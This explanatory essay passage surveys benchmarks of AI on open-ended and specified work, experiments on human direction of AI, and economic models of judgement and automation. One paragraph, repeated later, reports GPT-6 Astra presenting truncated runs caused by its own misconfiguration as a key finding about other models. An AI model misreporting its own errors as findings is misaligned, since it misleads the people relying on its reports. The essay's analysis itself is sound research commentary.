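They also make it risky to measure the effect of open-endedness by comparing pass rates across benchmarks. On two other benchmarks that Snorkel AI lists, the best agents passed 15.8% of tasks on building financial models in spreadsheets and 30.5% of tasks on making insurance decisions from incomplete evidence. The insurance tasks seem to need more judgement, but they may also be shorter or have easier criteria.

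GDPx has a similar limitation, because its scores don't show whether specified or open-ended work is harder for models. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it in November 2026, with 206 tasks from 11 fields in which it expects the most advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Some failures don't reflect skill, because safety filters can block the models from doing tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Law and finance tasks normally earn no partial credit. The paper breaks the scores down by field, but a field such as law includes both specified and open-ended work.

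In OpenAI's GDPval, a model also receives a full brief for a task from one of many jobs in the US economy. Experts then compare its work with a human professional's. A pass means that the model did at least as well as the professional on a task that somebody else had defined. Anson Ho of Epoch AI wrote in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better still, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. Ho attributes this gap to benchmarks' reliance on tidy, easily graded tasks. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham, also of Epoch AI, similarly concluded that month that tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

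More recent GDPval scores often compare models with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1861 on a later version called GDPval-AA v2, over 100 points more than Fable 5. These scores are Elo ratings, so a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of comparisons between them. With a lead of 100 points, Opus 5 should win about 64% of its comparisons with Fable 5. This lead doesn't measure how often either model would beat an expert.

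### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that professional freelancers have completed for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* values its 240 projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. The fields include architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications (Import AI, 2026). A project passes only if human evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the professional's, which is roughly the point at which a reasonable client would accept it.

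The July figures in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports results for Fable 5.2 at high effort.

| Model | Date of result | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% |
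| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

If all 240 projects were counted each time, the number of passes rose from 6 to 99 in 13 months. Some of the increase comes from the stronger scaffolds the Center for AI Safety used in July. The Decoder and Import AI both report a slightly higher score for Fable 5, 16.1%.

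The index provides little evidence about whether models can set objectives, because every project began with a brief the client had already written. For example, one client wanted an engagement ring re-created, so the freelancer did not have to decide whether the ring was needed. The early failures were also mostly failures of execution. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the index, reports that the work was below a professional standard in 45.6% of failures and that deliverables were incomplete or malformed in 35.7%.

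But the projects are not fully specified either. A freelancer given a brief for an animation still has to make hundreds of small choices, and no program can confirm that the result looks good. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on such work is evidence against the view that models improve only where an automatic check exists. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

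### A deadline nobody mentioned

Some clients leave something important out of their requests because they don't know about it. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this with 50 simulated tax clients and 1,789 files. The instructions are incomplete, records conflict, and a good result has to cover problems the client never raised.

In one case, Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they have lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told Anna that she would meet this condition on either date. It didn't warn her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through and she had to find another buyer.

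The agent already had the relevant date and knew the rule well enough to apply it. To give the warning, it needed to realise that Anna wanted to keep the tax break, not only to choose between two months. Recognising that goal required the agent to set a small part of the objective itself, in a task that was otherwise specified. Grading only the answer to her question would not have revealed the omission. Surge AI sells data and expert help for training models, so it has a commercial interest in showing such gaps.

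### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has gone furthest in testing models on a real organisation's daily work. In February 2026, Ho chose three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it. He judged each result by whether he would use it, then forecast when an agent would succeed on its first try. For the article task, the first try included two rounds of comments.

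| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a web tool for exploring an economic model with over 40 settings | Claude Code made a working site, but many predictions were far off and some features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about the results of a forecasting survey | Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a readable draft with so many small errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
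| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

These results aren't in the order we would expect from the five-step argument. Claude did worst at copying the article, which was the most fully specified task. Using a browser extension, it could not reliably copy and paste, and at one point it began reading the article through a series of screenshots. The difficulty was in operating a computer, which models have since become much better at, judging by the scores OpenAI published in September.

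The writing task fits the argument better. Ho finds writing an article easier than rebuilding the web tool, but expected AI to take longer to learn to write well, partly because developers can't easily measure whether writing has improved. Claude didn't have to think of a topic, and it received the data, earlier articles as examples of style, and about 40 comments on its drafts. The comments helped fix some problems, but new ones appeared.

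In a larger test in October, Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Epoch AI says each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. The graders used a rubric based on what Epoch AI expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean the model could take over the task.

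Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each. The leading models did best at coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to learn a pattern from examples, design an informative experiment or interpret its results. The models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

One of the worst errors came in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. One mistake like this can make a report misleading even if the report meets most of its rubric.

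The design tasks come closest to a direct comparison between specified and open-ended work. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now use AI for part of this work. But when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it included so much information that the result was hard to read, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style. An Epoch AI designer given the same task produced a simple, clean chart. The model could draw a chart but struggled to judge how much a reader needed to see, though the second task may also have been harder in other ways.

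### Why 65% is still a failure

According to Hong and colleagues, every result would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easiest items first, so the 65% figure doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run.

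A model can earn a high average score on a benchmark while failing many of the tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit but fully completed only 45.9% of the tasks. If every completed task earned full credit, it averaged about 58% on the tasks it failed.

Partly finished work can still save time if finding and fixing its faults is quicker than starting again. Ho decided that the draft of the article would not save time, even though it was readable. The benefit of a higher score may therefore come suddenly. A rise from 65% to 90% might change little if someone still has to check everything, but a further rise to 100% would let Epoch AI hand over the task, as it partly did with basic charts.

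The standard may be stricter than the one Epoch AI's staff face. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments on his drafts, but the models in the October test got none. An employee who had to submit a first draft might not score 100% either.

No model met the employee standard on any task in Hong's November update. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre at the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

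No model passed any of the tasks, partly because Epoch AI had already removed the one that a model could do. The kinds of errors the models made are more informative. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model with that preference may not revise a cluttered chart, even if it could draw a clean one.

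### Is the gap closing?

Models are clearly improving at both kinds of work, but it is harder to tell whether they are catching up on open-ended work. Nielsen (2026), in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, argues that AI improves just as fast at work whose results are hard to check as at other work, but starts later. Nielsen expects AI to beat people by 2030 at every website and software design task with a checkable result. People would still decide what is worth doing and get their colleagues to agree.

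If Nielsen is right, the gap in scores can widen and then narrow even though the delay never changes. Suppose success on specified tasks rises from 1% to 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% in successive years, and open-ended tasks follow the same path one year later. The gap is 9 percentage points in the second year, 40 in the third and fourth, and 9 again in the fifth. Someone who compared only two of those years could conclude that open-ended work was falling further behind (years two and three) or catching up (years four and five).

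To measure the delay, researchers need scores for both kinds of work from several generations of models, all tested on the same tasks by the same graders. Epoch AI's tests come closest to this but cover only a few weeks. If the October and November averages are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while OpenAI's gained nothing between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. So the gap isn't closing at the same speed for every developer, and a higher score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't guarantee better office work.

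Mollick also sees a large improvement in Fable 5.2, which he considers almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He does not extend this claim to most whole jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them. He thinks the model's weaknesses in the areas where it falls well behind people are harder to describe now that they no longer involve simple errors or invented facts. They are presumably also harder to test for.

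### What an employer knows

Models may sometimes appear to have poor judgement because they lack information. An experienced employee knows which readers matter, what the director dislikes and why the last project failed, and much of this isn't written down. If missing information explained the whole gap between models and experienced employees, employers could close much of it by keeping better records and giving models access to them, even if the models' judgement didn't improve.

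The November results weakly support this explanation. On the data centre task, two models met the standard for contractors, who also lack an employee's background knowledge. But Epoch AI may simply demand less of contractors. Ho thinks Claude's article suffered partly because Claude had too little information about his preferences as a writer, though he also blames its data analysis and graphs. He expects models to get better at learning such preferences.

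Other failures are harder to explain this way. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but didn't draw the right lesson from them, and it produced a cluttered graphic. Anna's agent could have warned her about the deadline without any inside knowledge. GPT-6 Astra treated runs cut off by its own limit as a discovery about other models, an error that any careful researcher from outside Epoch AI could have caught on the first day.

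## Whether human direction improves what AI produces

A person who notices a cluttered chart or a forgotten deadline can improve an AI's work. The economic argument for open-ended work assumes that an AI usually does better with a person directing it than it does alone. The failures of AI agents don't prove this, because the person may add nothing or make the work worse. To test it, researchers have to compare people directing AI with AI working alone, but few experiments measure how the AI does alone.

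### A market for small computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, made this comparison with games that people paid to play. In July 2026, 296 people from an online research platform each improved three simple black-and-white games, such as a version of Pong, by sending instructions to a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. They could send three messages per game and had to try the current version before each one. For comparison, the researchers asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to redesign the same kinds of game "to be much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". Sonnet answered with a single paragraph, which went to the same coding agent, and had no chance to see or improve the result.

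The participants then became customers. Each stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play an improved game instead of the basic one for at least a minute. A spinner picked a random price. If it was below the stated maximum, the customer paid that price and played the improved game. Otherwise, the customer played the basic game for free. The stated maximum affected whether customers bought but not what they paid, so they gained nothing by misstating it. Designers earned whatever their customers said they would pay.

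In a second study, 180 people with creative jobs designed games in the same way. Of these, 51 worked in video games, 70 were graphic designers and 59 made online content. A third study had 549 new customers value and rate games from all three sources. For *Production with and by AI*, Conlon (2026) registered the first study's design before it began and added the other two in August, after the first had finished.

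Customers in the first study would pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for people's. The professionals did better against the AI than the amateurs did, but they also lost. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the prices or ratings vary. In the first study, the 10-cent gap was 0.31 standard deviations.

| Measure | Amateurs | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
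| Average price customers would pay for their games | $0.37 | $0.35 |
| Average price they expected | $0.52 | $0.55 |
| Lead over the AI they expected before seeing its idea | 9 cents | 17 cents |
| How far their prices fell short of the AI's | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| How far their quality ratings fell short of the AI's | 0.34 | 0.21 |

The two average prices come from different groups of customers, so they don't show that amateurs outsold professionals. Customers rated the AI's games as more creative, more fun and more polished than those of either amateurs or professionals. The AI was also ahead among the highest-priced games, where a few brilliant designers would have stood out, although not every difference there was statistically significant.

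Effort may explain part of the gap. Amateurs wrote a total of 60 words of instructions per game and professionals wrote 89, while Sonnet's single message averaged 235. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that coming up with ideas and judging them tires people, whereas a model does both easily. Someone designing a game for a 37-cent bonus has little reason to try as hard as a studio designer with months to work on one.

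The designers changed their forecasts as soon as they read the AI's idea. They expected its game to win before they had played it. Perhaps the longer text just impressed them, but they may have recognised a better idea than their own. If so, they could have added value by choosing among several AI ideas or by combining one with theirs, but no group in the experiment did this. Watching the AI helped the designers make later games that got higher ratings for creativity and polish, but customers still valued those games less than the AI's.

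Sonnet also had some human direction. The researchers chose the product and the customers, and told the model to aim for fun and creativity. Both sides were filling in the details of an objective that someone else had set.

### The wider record

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern across 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers and extract 1,955 results, and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, after a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

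Only 171 of the results included a score for AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. In a recent forecasting contest run by Csaszar and his colleagues, for example, averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's made the forecast less accurate.

The figure of 0.35 probably overstates the harm, because it compares the combination with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher, and the higher scorer has often had some luck. The better performer was sometimes the person. The results varied widely, and the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which often test models that are a year or more old.

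Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but two experiments assigned the parts deliberately.

### Which part the person does

In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), people gave much better direction than AI did. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal by having GPT-5 write drawing code. In each of 15 rounds, a selector kept the better of the last two versions, and an instructor then told GPT-5 what to change. Across 20 experiments with 737 people, Hu and colleagues varied who did each job. Separate groups of people rated how closely the drawings matched the original. The table gives average ratings near the end of the process, with higher ratings for closer matches.

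| Instructor | Selector | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | About 2.7 |
| People | GPT-5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | About 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 |

The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance, so letting GPT-5 do the selecting did not make the results detectably worse. When GPT-5 gave the instructions, having a person select helped a lot but did not make up for the weaker instructions. GPT-5 wrote an average of 755 words describing the animal, while people wrote an average of 18 words about what to change. Limiting GPT-5 to 30 words or fewer did not help, so the length of its instructions was not the problem.

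After the first round, people and GPT-5 had scored about the same. In later rounds, the drawings improved under human instructors and got worse under GPT-5. This may explain much of the conflict with the game experiment, in which the AI had only one round and never had to diagnose a fault in its own work. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the single round as a handicap, but it could have helped a model with GPT-5's weakness. Newer models may have less of this weakness. Opus 4.5 trailed people by less than half as much as GPT-5 did, and Hu and colleagues tested no newer model.

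People can also make a collection of work more varied. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 333 people and an AI produced 427 versions of short stories by passing them along a chain from planner to writer to reviewers and revisers. Readers rated the final all-AI stories 5.1 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.4 for the all-human ones. But the all-AI stories were much less varied, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.53 for the all-human stories on a measure equal to one minus the average similarity between stories on the same theme. Variety rose to 0.36, with no detectable loss of creativity, when a person wrote only the plan, but reached just 0.21 when people only reviewed.

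Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old, and with about 24 chains in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference in creativity. Their results still point to a limitation of the game market, where customers valued each game separately. A publisher that released 300 games from the same prompt might sell few of the later ones because they resembled the earlier ones. Mollick's agents built three separate whirlwinds of animals, which suggests that current models still have this problem.

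### Entrepreneurs who choose their own advice

A person's choices can matter even when the AI supplies all the ideas. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an adviser built on GPT-4. The published version of their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

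The two groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different suggestions. For instance, cutting prices might help a shop with unsold stock but ruin one that barely covers its costs, and the owner knows which kind of shop they run.

This is good evidence that selection matters, but it doesn't show that people select better than AI would. The study had no group in which GPT-4 chose which suggestions to follow, and the weaker entrepreneurs might have done better that way. A current model with access to the shop's accounts might also give less generic advice, leaving the owner fewer bad suggestions to reject.

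### Whether buyers pay for a human maker

People might keep a role even if they don't improve the product, because some customers want a person to have made it. In a survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by people. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which thousands of readers rated the same text lower when they believed a machine had written it. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies in which listeners enjoyed and even preferred AI songs, but their preferences shifted once they knew the source.

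The effect is harder to find when people have to spend time, money or effort. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 people read the start of a story labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story but did not change how long they spent reading or how much money or work they would give to read the rest, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

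Conlon and Schwardmann got the same result with games. Customers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's when they didn't know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Most had noticed the label, since they later recalled it correctly for 92.8% of games. Without the label, they could not tell who had designed a game, and put the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for people's. Telling customers that the designer would receive their money made no difference either.

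These prices don't rule out a modest preference for human work. Judging from the reported *p*-value, disclosure could have shifted the gap by six or seven cents in people's favour without the study detecting it. That would be enough to cancel the AI's lead, though the best estimate of the shift is close to zero.

How much people prefer human work also depends on the product. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists the usual explanations for the preference, which are that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to its maker, and the experience that a human mind brings to it. A one-minute game by a stranger offers far less of these than a song by a favourite singer. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to markets with stars, such as music and books. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* points out that attitudes may also change as AI work becomes common.

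If such a premium lasts, it will protect some human work, but it won't be evidence that people have better judgement. A customer who wants a song by a person will pay for one even if an AI would have written a better song.

### When a person adds something

The value of human direction depends a lot on whether the person knows something the model doesn't. The game designers had no private information about their customers, so they could contribute only taste and effort. Hu and colleagues' instructors could see what was wrong with a drawing when GPT-5 apparently could not. The Kenyan entrepreneurs knew their own shops, but this helped only those who used the knowledge well.

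It also matters whose goal the work serves. The designers were trying to please strangers, and a model trained on millions of opinions about games may predict strangers' tastes better than any one person can. But when a parent wants a game for a daughter's birthday, the parent decides what counts as a good result, and so supplies the *u* in the expected payoff. Even the paid designers valued their games for their own sake. For 71.5% of the amateurs' games, the designer would pay for a personal link to the game, and the average price across all the games was $0.32. Nobody asked what they would pay for a link to the AI's version, so we don't know whether they would have preferred their own.

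Whether human direction is worth paying for depends on how much a mistake costs. It is worth more for business advice, where a mistake can close a shop, than for a game, where a mistake wastes a minute of a customer's time. Suppose an AI adviser makes a serious mistake in 5% of cases, and a consultant who charges $50 to review the advice catches half of these. The review pays for itself only if a mistake costs more than $2,000, because 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $50. If the consultant also wrongly rejects 5% of the good advice, and good advice is worth $1,000, the threshold rises to $3,900.

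With a better model, mistakes have to be even more expensive to justify paying a consultant to review the AI's advice. If the AI makes serious mistakes in only 1% of cases, a mistake has to cost more than $10,000, even if the consultant never rejects good advice. Fewer clients have enough at stake to need a consultant, even though the consultant is as skilled as before.

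## What the limit would imply for the value of open-ended work

Most economists who expect open-ended work to gain value have a different case in mind from the consultant's. They assume that AI keeps improving at specified tasks but stays poor at setting objectives and judging results. If this limit is real and lasts, several simple models imply that the work left to people will matter more to the final result. Whether the people who do that work will earn more depends largely on how many of them are needed.

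### When only part of the work speeds up

A *bottleneck task* is one that limits total output because the other tasks cannot make up for it. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and people spend 20 of them deciding what to do and judging the results. If AI does the other 80 hours of work 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 hours, which is about 4.8 times faster overall. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 5. The human work now takes 96% of the project's time, up from 20%, so a firm in a hurry has good reason to pay for someone who decides quickly and well.

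How much it will pay depends on whether extra machine work can stand in for some of the human work. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input can replace another in producing something. If σ is 0.5 and human judgement becomes 10% more expensive relative to machine work, firms use about 5% less of it relative to machine work. Let *M* be the amount of specified work, which machines do, and *H* the amount of open-ended work, which people do. The production function with constant elasticity of substitution is

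*Y* = [*aM*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*H*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *Y* is output, and *a* is the weight of specified work. If each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, the human share of income is

(1 − *a*)*H*^*r* / [*aM*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*H*^*r*]

When σ is below 1, *r* is negative, so *M*^*r* shrinks as machines do more work, and the human share rises towards 100%. When σ is above 1, *M*^*r* grows and the human share falls towards zero. When σ is exactly 1, the share stays at 1 − *a*. The table starts with open-ended work earning 20% of income and then multiplies machine work by 100, while people do as much open-ended work as before.

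| σ | Output | Human share of income | Pay for an hour of open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 times | Over 99.9% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 96% | 23 times |
| 1 | 40 times | 20% | 40 times |
| 2 | 67 times | 2% | 8 times |

The second row reproduces the bottleneck calculation. Pay rises in every row, even where the human share falls sharply, because machine work makes each human hour more productive as long as machines can't do that hour's work. But the table leaves out the people who used to do the specified work, who lose that income unless they find other paid work.

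*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets σ at 0.3 for tasks in the US economy, which it calls *weak links*. Its evidence includes the share of business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. With σ at 0.3, the paper's formula implies that if AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP, GDP would rise by only 19%. If σ were 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

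Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to objective-setting. Computers do matrix calculations at enormous speed, he writes, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert". In a talk on the same subject, he argues that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns.

None of these estimates measures how easily execution can replace judgement, which probably varies with the kind of work. Where experiments are as cheap as those of Kanke's agents, machine work can replace judgement, and σ could well be above 1. For clinical trials, the economists' low values look more plausible.

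### When one weak step spoils the result

A project can fail because one part of it is bad, even if the rest is good. The economist Michael Kremer described this in 1993 with a model partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after rubber seals called O-rings leaked. In the O-ring model, the qualities of the steps are multiplied together. Ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time give a good result about 90% of the time. If one of them succeeds only 65% of the time, the figure falls to about 59%.

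Someone who could bring that weak step up to 99% would add 31 percentage points. If the other nine steps were only 90% reliable, the same improvement would add 13 points. A person who can do the weak step well therefore becomes more valuable as machines get better at the other steps.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the model, which assumes that the quality of a task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. If a machine takes over five of ten tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the others and does them twice as well. Total output then rises as long as the machine is more than half as good as the worker was. In general, a machine that takes *k* of *n* tasks has to exceed

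((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*)

of the worker's old quality. For eight tasks out of ten, that is about 67%.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a worker's income can rise when a machine takes over part of the job, and that forecasts based on the average exposure of tasks to AI overstate job losses. However, their assumption that workers do the remaining tasks better when they have more time is doubtful for judgement. An accountant with twice as long to check a set of books will probably catch more errors, but a manager who spends twice as long choosing a project may not choose a better one.

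### When someone has to check the work

The O-ring calculation assumes that nobody notices the bad step. A firm can often catch it, at the price of somebody's time. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours, an AI does it acceptably with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the person redoes every failure from the beginning and the AI's work is free, delegation saves time when

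*c* + (1 − *p*)*T* < *T*, or more simply *c* < *pT*

Fable 5.2 passed about 41% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. If an AI succeeded at that rate on eight-hour jobs, and a person spent an hour checking each result and redid the failures, a job would take 1 + 0.59 × 8, or 5.7, hours on average. With four hours of checking it would take 8.7, longer than without AI. The AI would save time only if checking took less than about 3.3 hours. For an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time, like the best one in October 2025, that limit would have been 12 minutes.

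The person could also ask the AI to try again instead of redoing the work. If each attempt has an independent 41% chance of success and takes an hour to check, the average time falls from 5.7 hours to 2.4 (1/0.41). But an agent that has misread the brief will probably misread it again, so the true average should be between those two figures.

These sums give firms a reason to automate specified tasks first, even if AI is equally good at open-ended ones. An automated test can check a software repair in seconds, while a reader may need half a day to tell whether a market analysis asked the right question. This supports the conclusion of the five-step argument without assuming any weakness in AI's judgement.

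AI models also shift people's work toward checking. Suppose a model's output is acceptable 90% of the time, checking it takes four hours, and a person redoes the job when the output fails. A job that used to take eight hours then takes 4.8 on average, four of them spent checking. A colleague who could check equally well in one hour would cut the total to 1.8. An employer should pay more for that colleague than for someone who does the original job slightly faster.

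AI may replace much less work than it can do because of checking, liability and the difficulty of fitting it into a firm's other work. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI will eventually be able to do about 60% of tasks but that these frictions will limit the share it replaces to about 48%. Both numbers are model inputs, not measurements, and better tools for checking AI's work could reduce the difference.

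### Judgement as a complement

Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask which kinds of judgement complement a tool that makes work easier to carry out. They find that such a tool always raises the value of *opportunity judgement*, the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving.

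In their simplest model, a worker improves a design in rounds. In each round the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ and gains *m* by making it, and the process ends the first time the worker spots nothing. The expected total *V* therefore satisfies *V* = γ(*m* + *V*), which gives

*V* = γ*m*/(1 − γ)

A worker with γ = 0.5 expects to gain *m*, and one with γ = 0.9 expects 9*m*. If a tool doubles *m*, the better worker's lead doubles too, from 8 to 16 times the original *m*.

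*Payoff judgement* is the ability to choose the right action once the situation is clear, such as the right treatment for a diagnosis. It corresponds to the values *u* in the formula for expected payoff. A tool doesn't always make it more valuable. A doctor with a diagnostic program will put less effort into the diagnosis, and if that lowers the overall quality of the work, knowing the right treatment is worth less than before. This is the kind of judgement these economists wrote about in 2019, and it is less certain than the other kind to gain value from a tool.

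*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) also predicts that inequality may fall and then rise. At first, AI replaces skill in carrying out work, which helps people who lack that skill. In a 2023 study of call-centre staff that the paper cites, novices became 34% more productive with AI, while experienced workers' productivity hardly changed. Later, when everyone can carry out work easily, differences in judgement account for more of the differences in pay. Agrawal and colleagues expect the distribution of judgement to increasingly determine the distribution of wealth.

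This argument holds only if the tool does not supply the judgement. If it also raised the weaker worker's γ from 0.5 to 0.9, by suggesting improvements the worker had missed, the two workers would gain equally and the premium for judgement would disappear. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this in their general model, where generative AI provides some of both kinds of judgement, and they accept that better AI may change which kinds remain scarce.

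Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reaches a more modest conclusion from a similar premise. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* defines *hard-to-learn tasks* as those in which the right decision depends on many details of the context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. MIT Sloan gives the example of diagnosing a persistent cough. To estimate the effect of AI, Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks it affects by the average saving on each. If AI cut costs by 10% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.5%. He estimated a rise of at most 0.66% over ten years, and thought even that was too high because the early evidence came from easy tasks.

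That estimate is out of date because it rests on what models could do before 2025. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel disputed it even then, questioning some of the choices behind it and putting the effect at 0.7 percentage points a year instead of less than 0.1.

His definition is close to the second step of the five-step argument, but it doesn't imply higher pay for open-ended work. In the production function, people gain because machines multiply the amount of specified work that gets done. If AI saves only a little on that work, the people who do the rest gain only a little, so someone who expects AI to have small effects can't also expect it to make judgement vastly more valuable.

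### Messy jobs

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* that a job is protected when its tasks are hard to separate. Owens describes the opposite of a messy job as a clean one, which consists of a single, repeated task that someone can check. Garicano's example of a clean job is long-distance truck driving. His favourite example of a messy job is a bank manager who looks after small businesses. AI can research a client's finances, but the manager uses that research in the client meeting, so handing the research to somebody else makes both the research and the meeting worse.

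*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this as a job that bundles two tasks. When a firm can separate the tasks cheaply, the bundle is weak, and AI takes one task and leaves the person a narrower job. When separating them is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI improves the work, but the person still sells the whole service and keeps more of the revenue.

Garicano gives three reasons in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* why a bundle of tasks can be strong. Customers may bring problems that nobody can sort in advance, so a firm would have to keep switching between machine and person. Doing one task may make the worker better at another, as when a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan more accurately. And when several contributors produce one result, it may be hard to tell who caused a failure, so clients want one person to be responsible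 for all of it.

Garicano also thinks that organisations need someone with the authority to settle disputes that contracts don't cover. If an electrician and a plumber both need the same wall on the same day, somebody has to decide who waits, and the one who waits has to accept the decision. A manager can be sued or fired for a bad decision, which gives people a reason to trust the process. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire this authority, but the licensing bodies, company registers and courts behind human managers took centuries to build.

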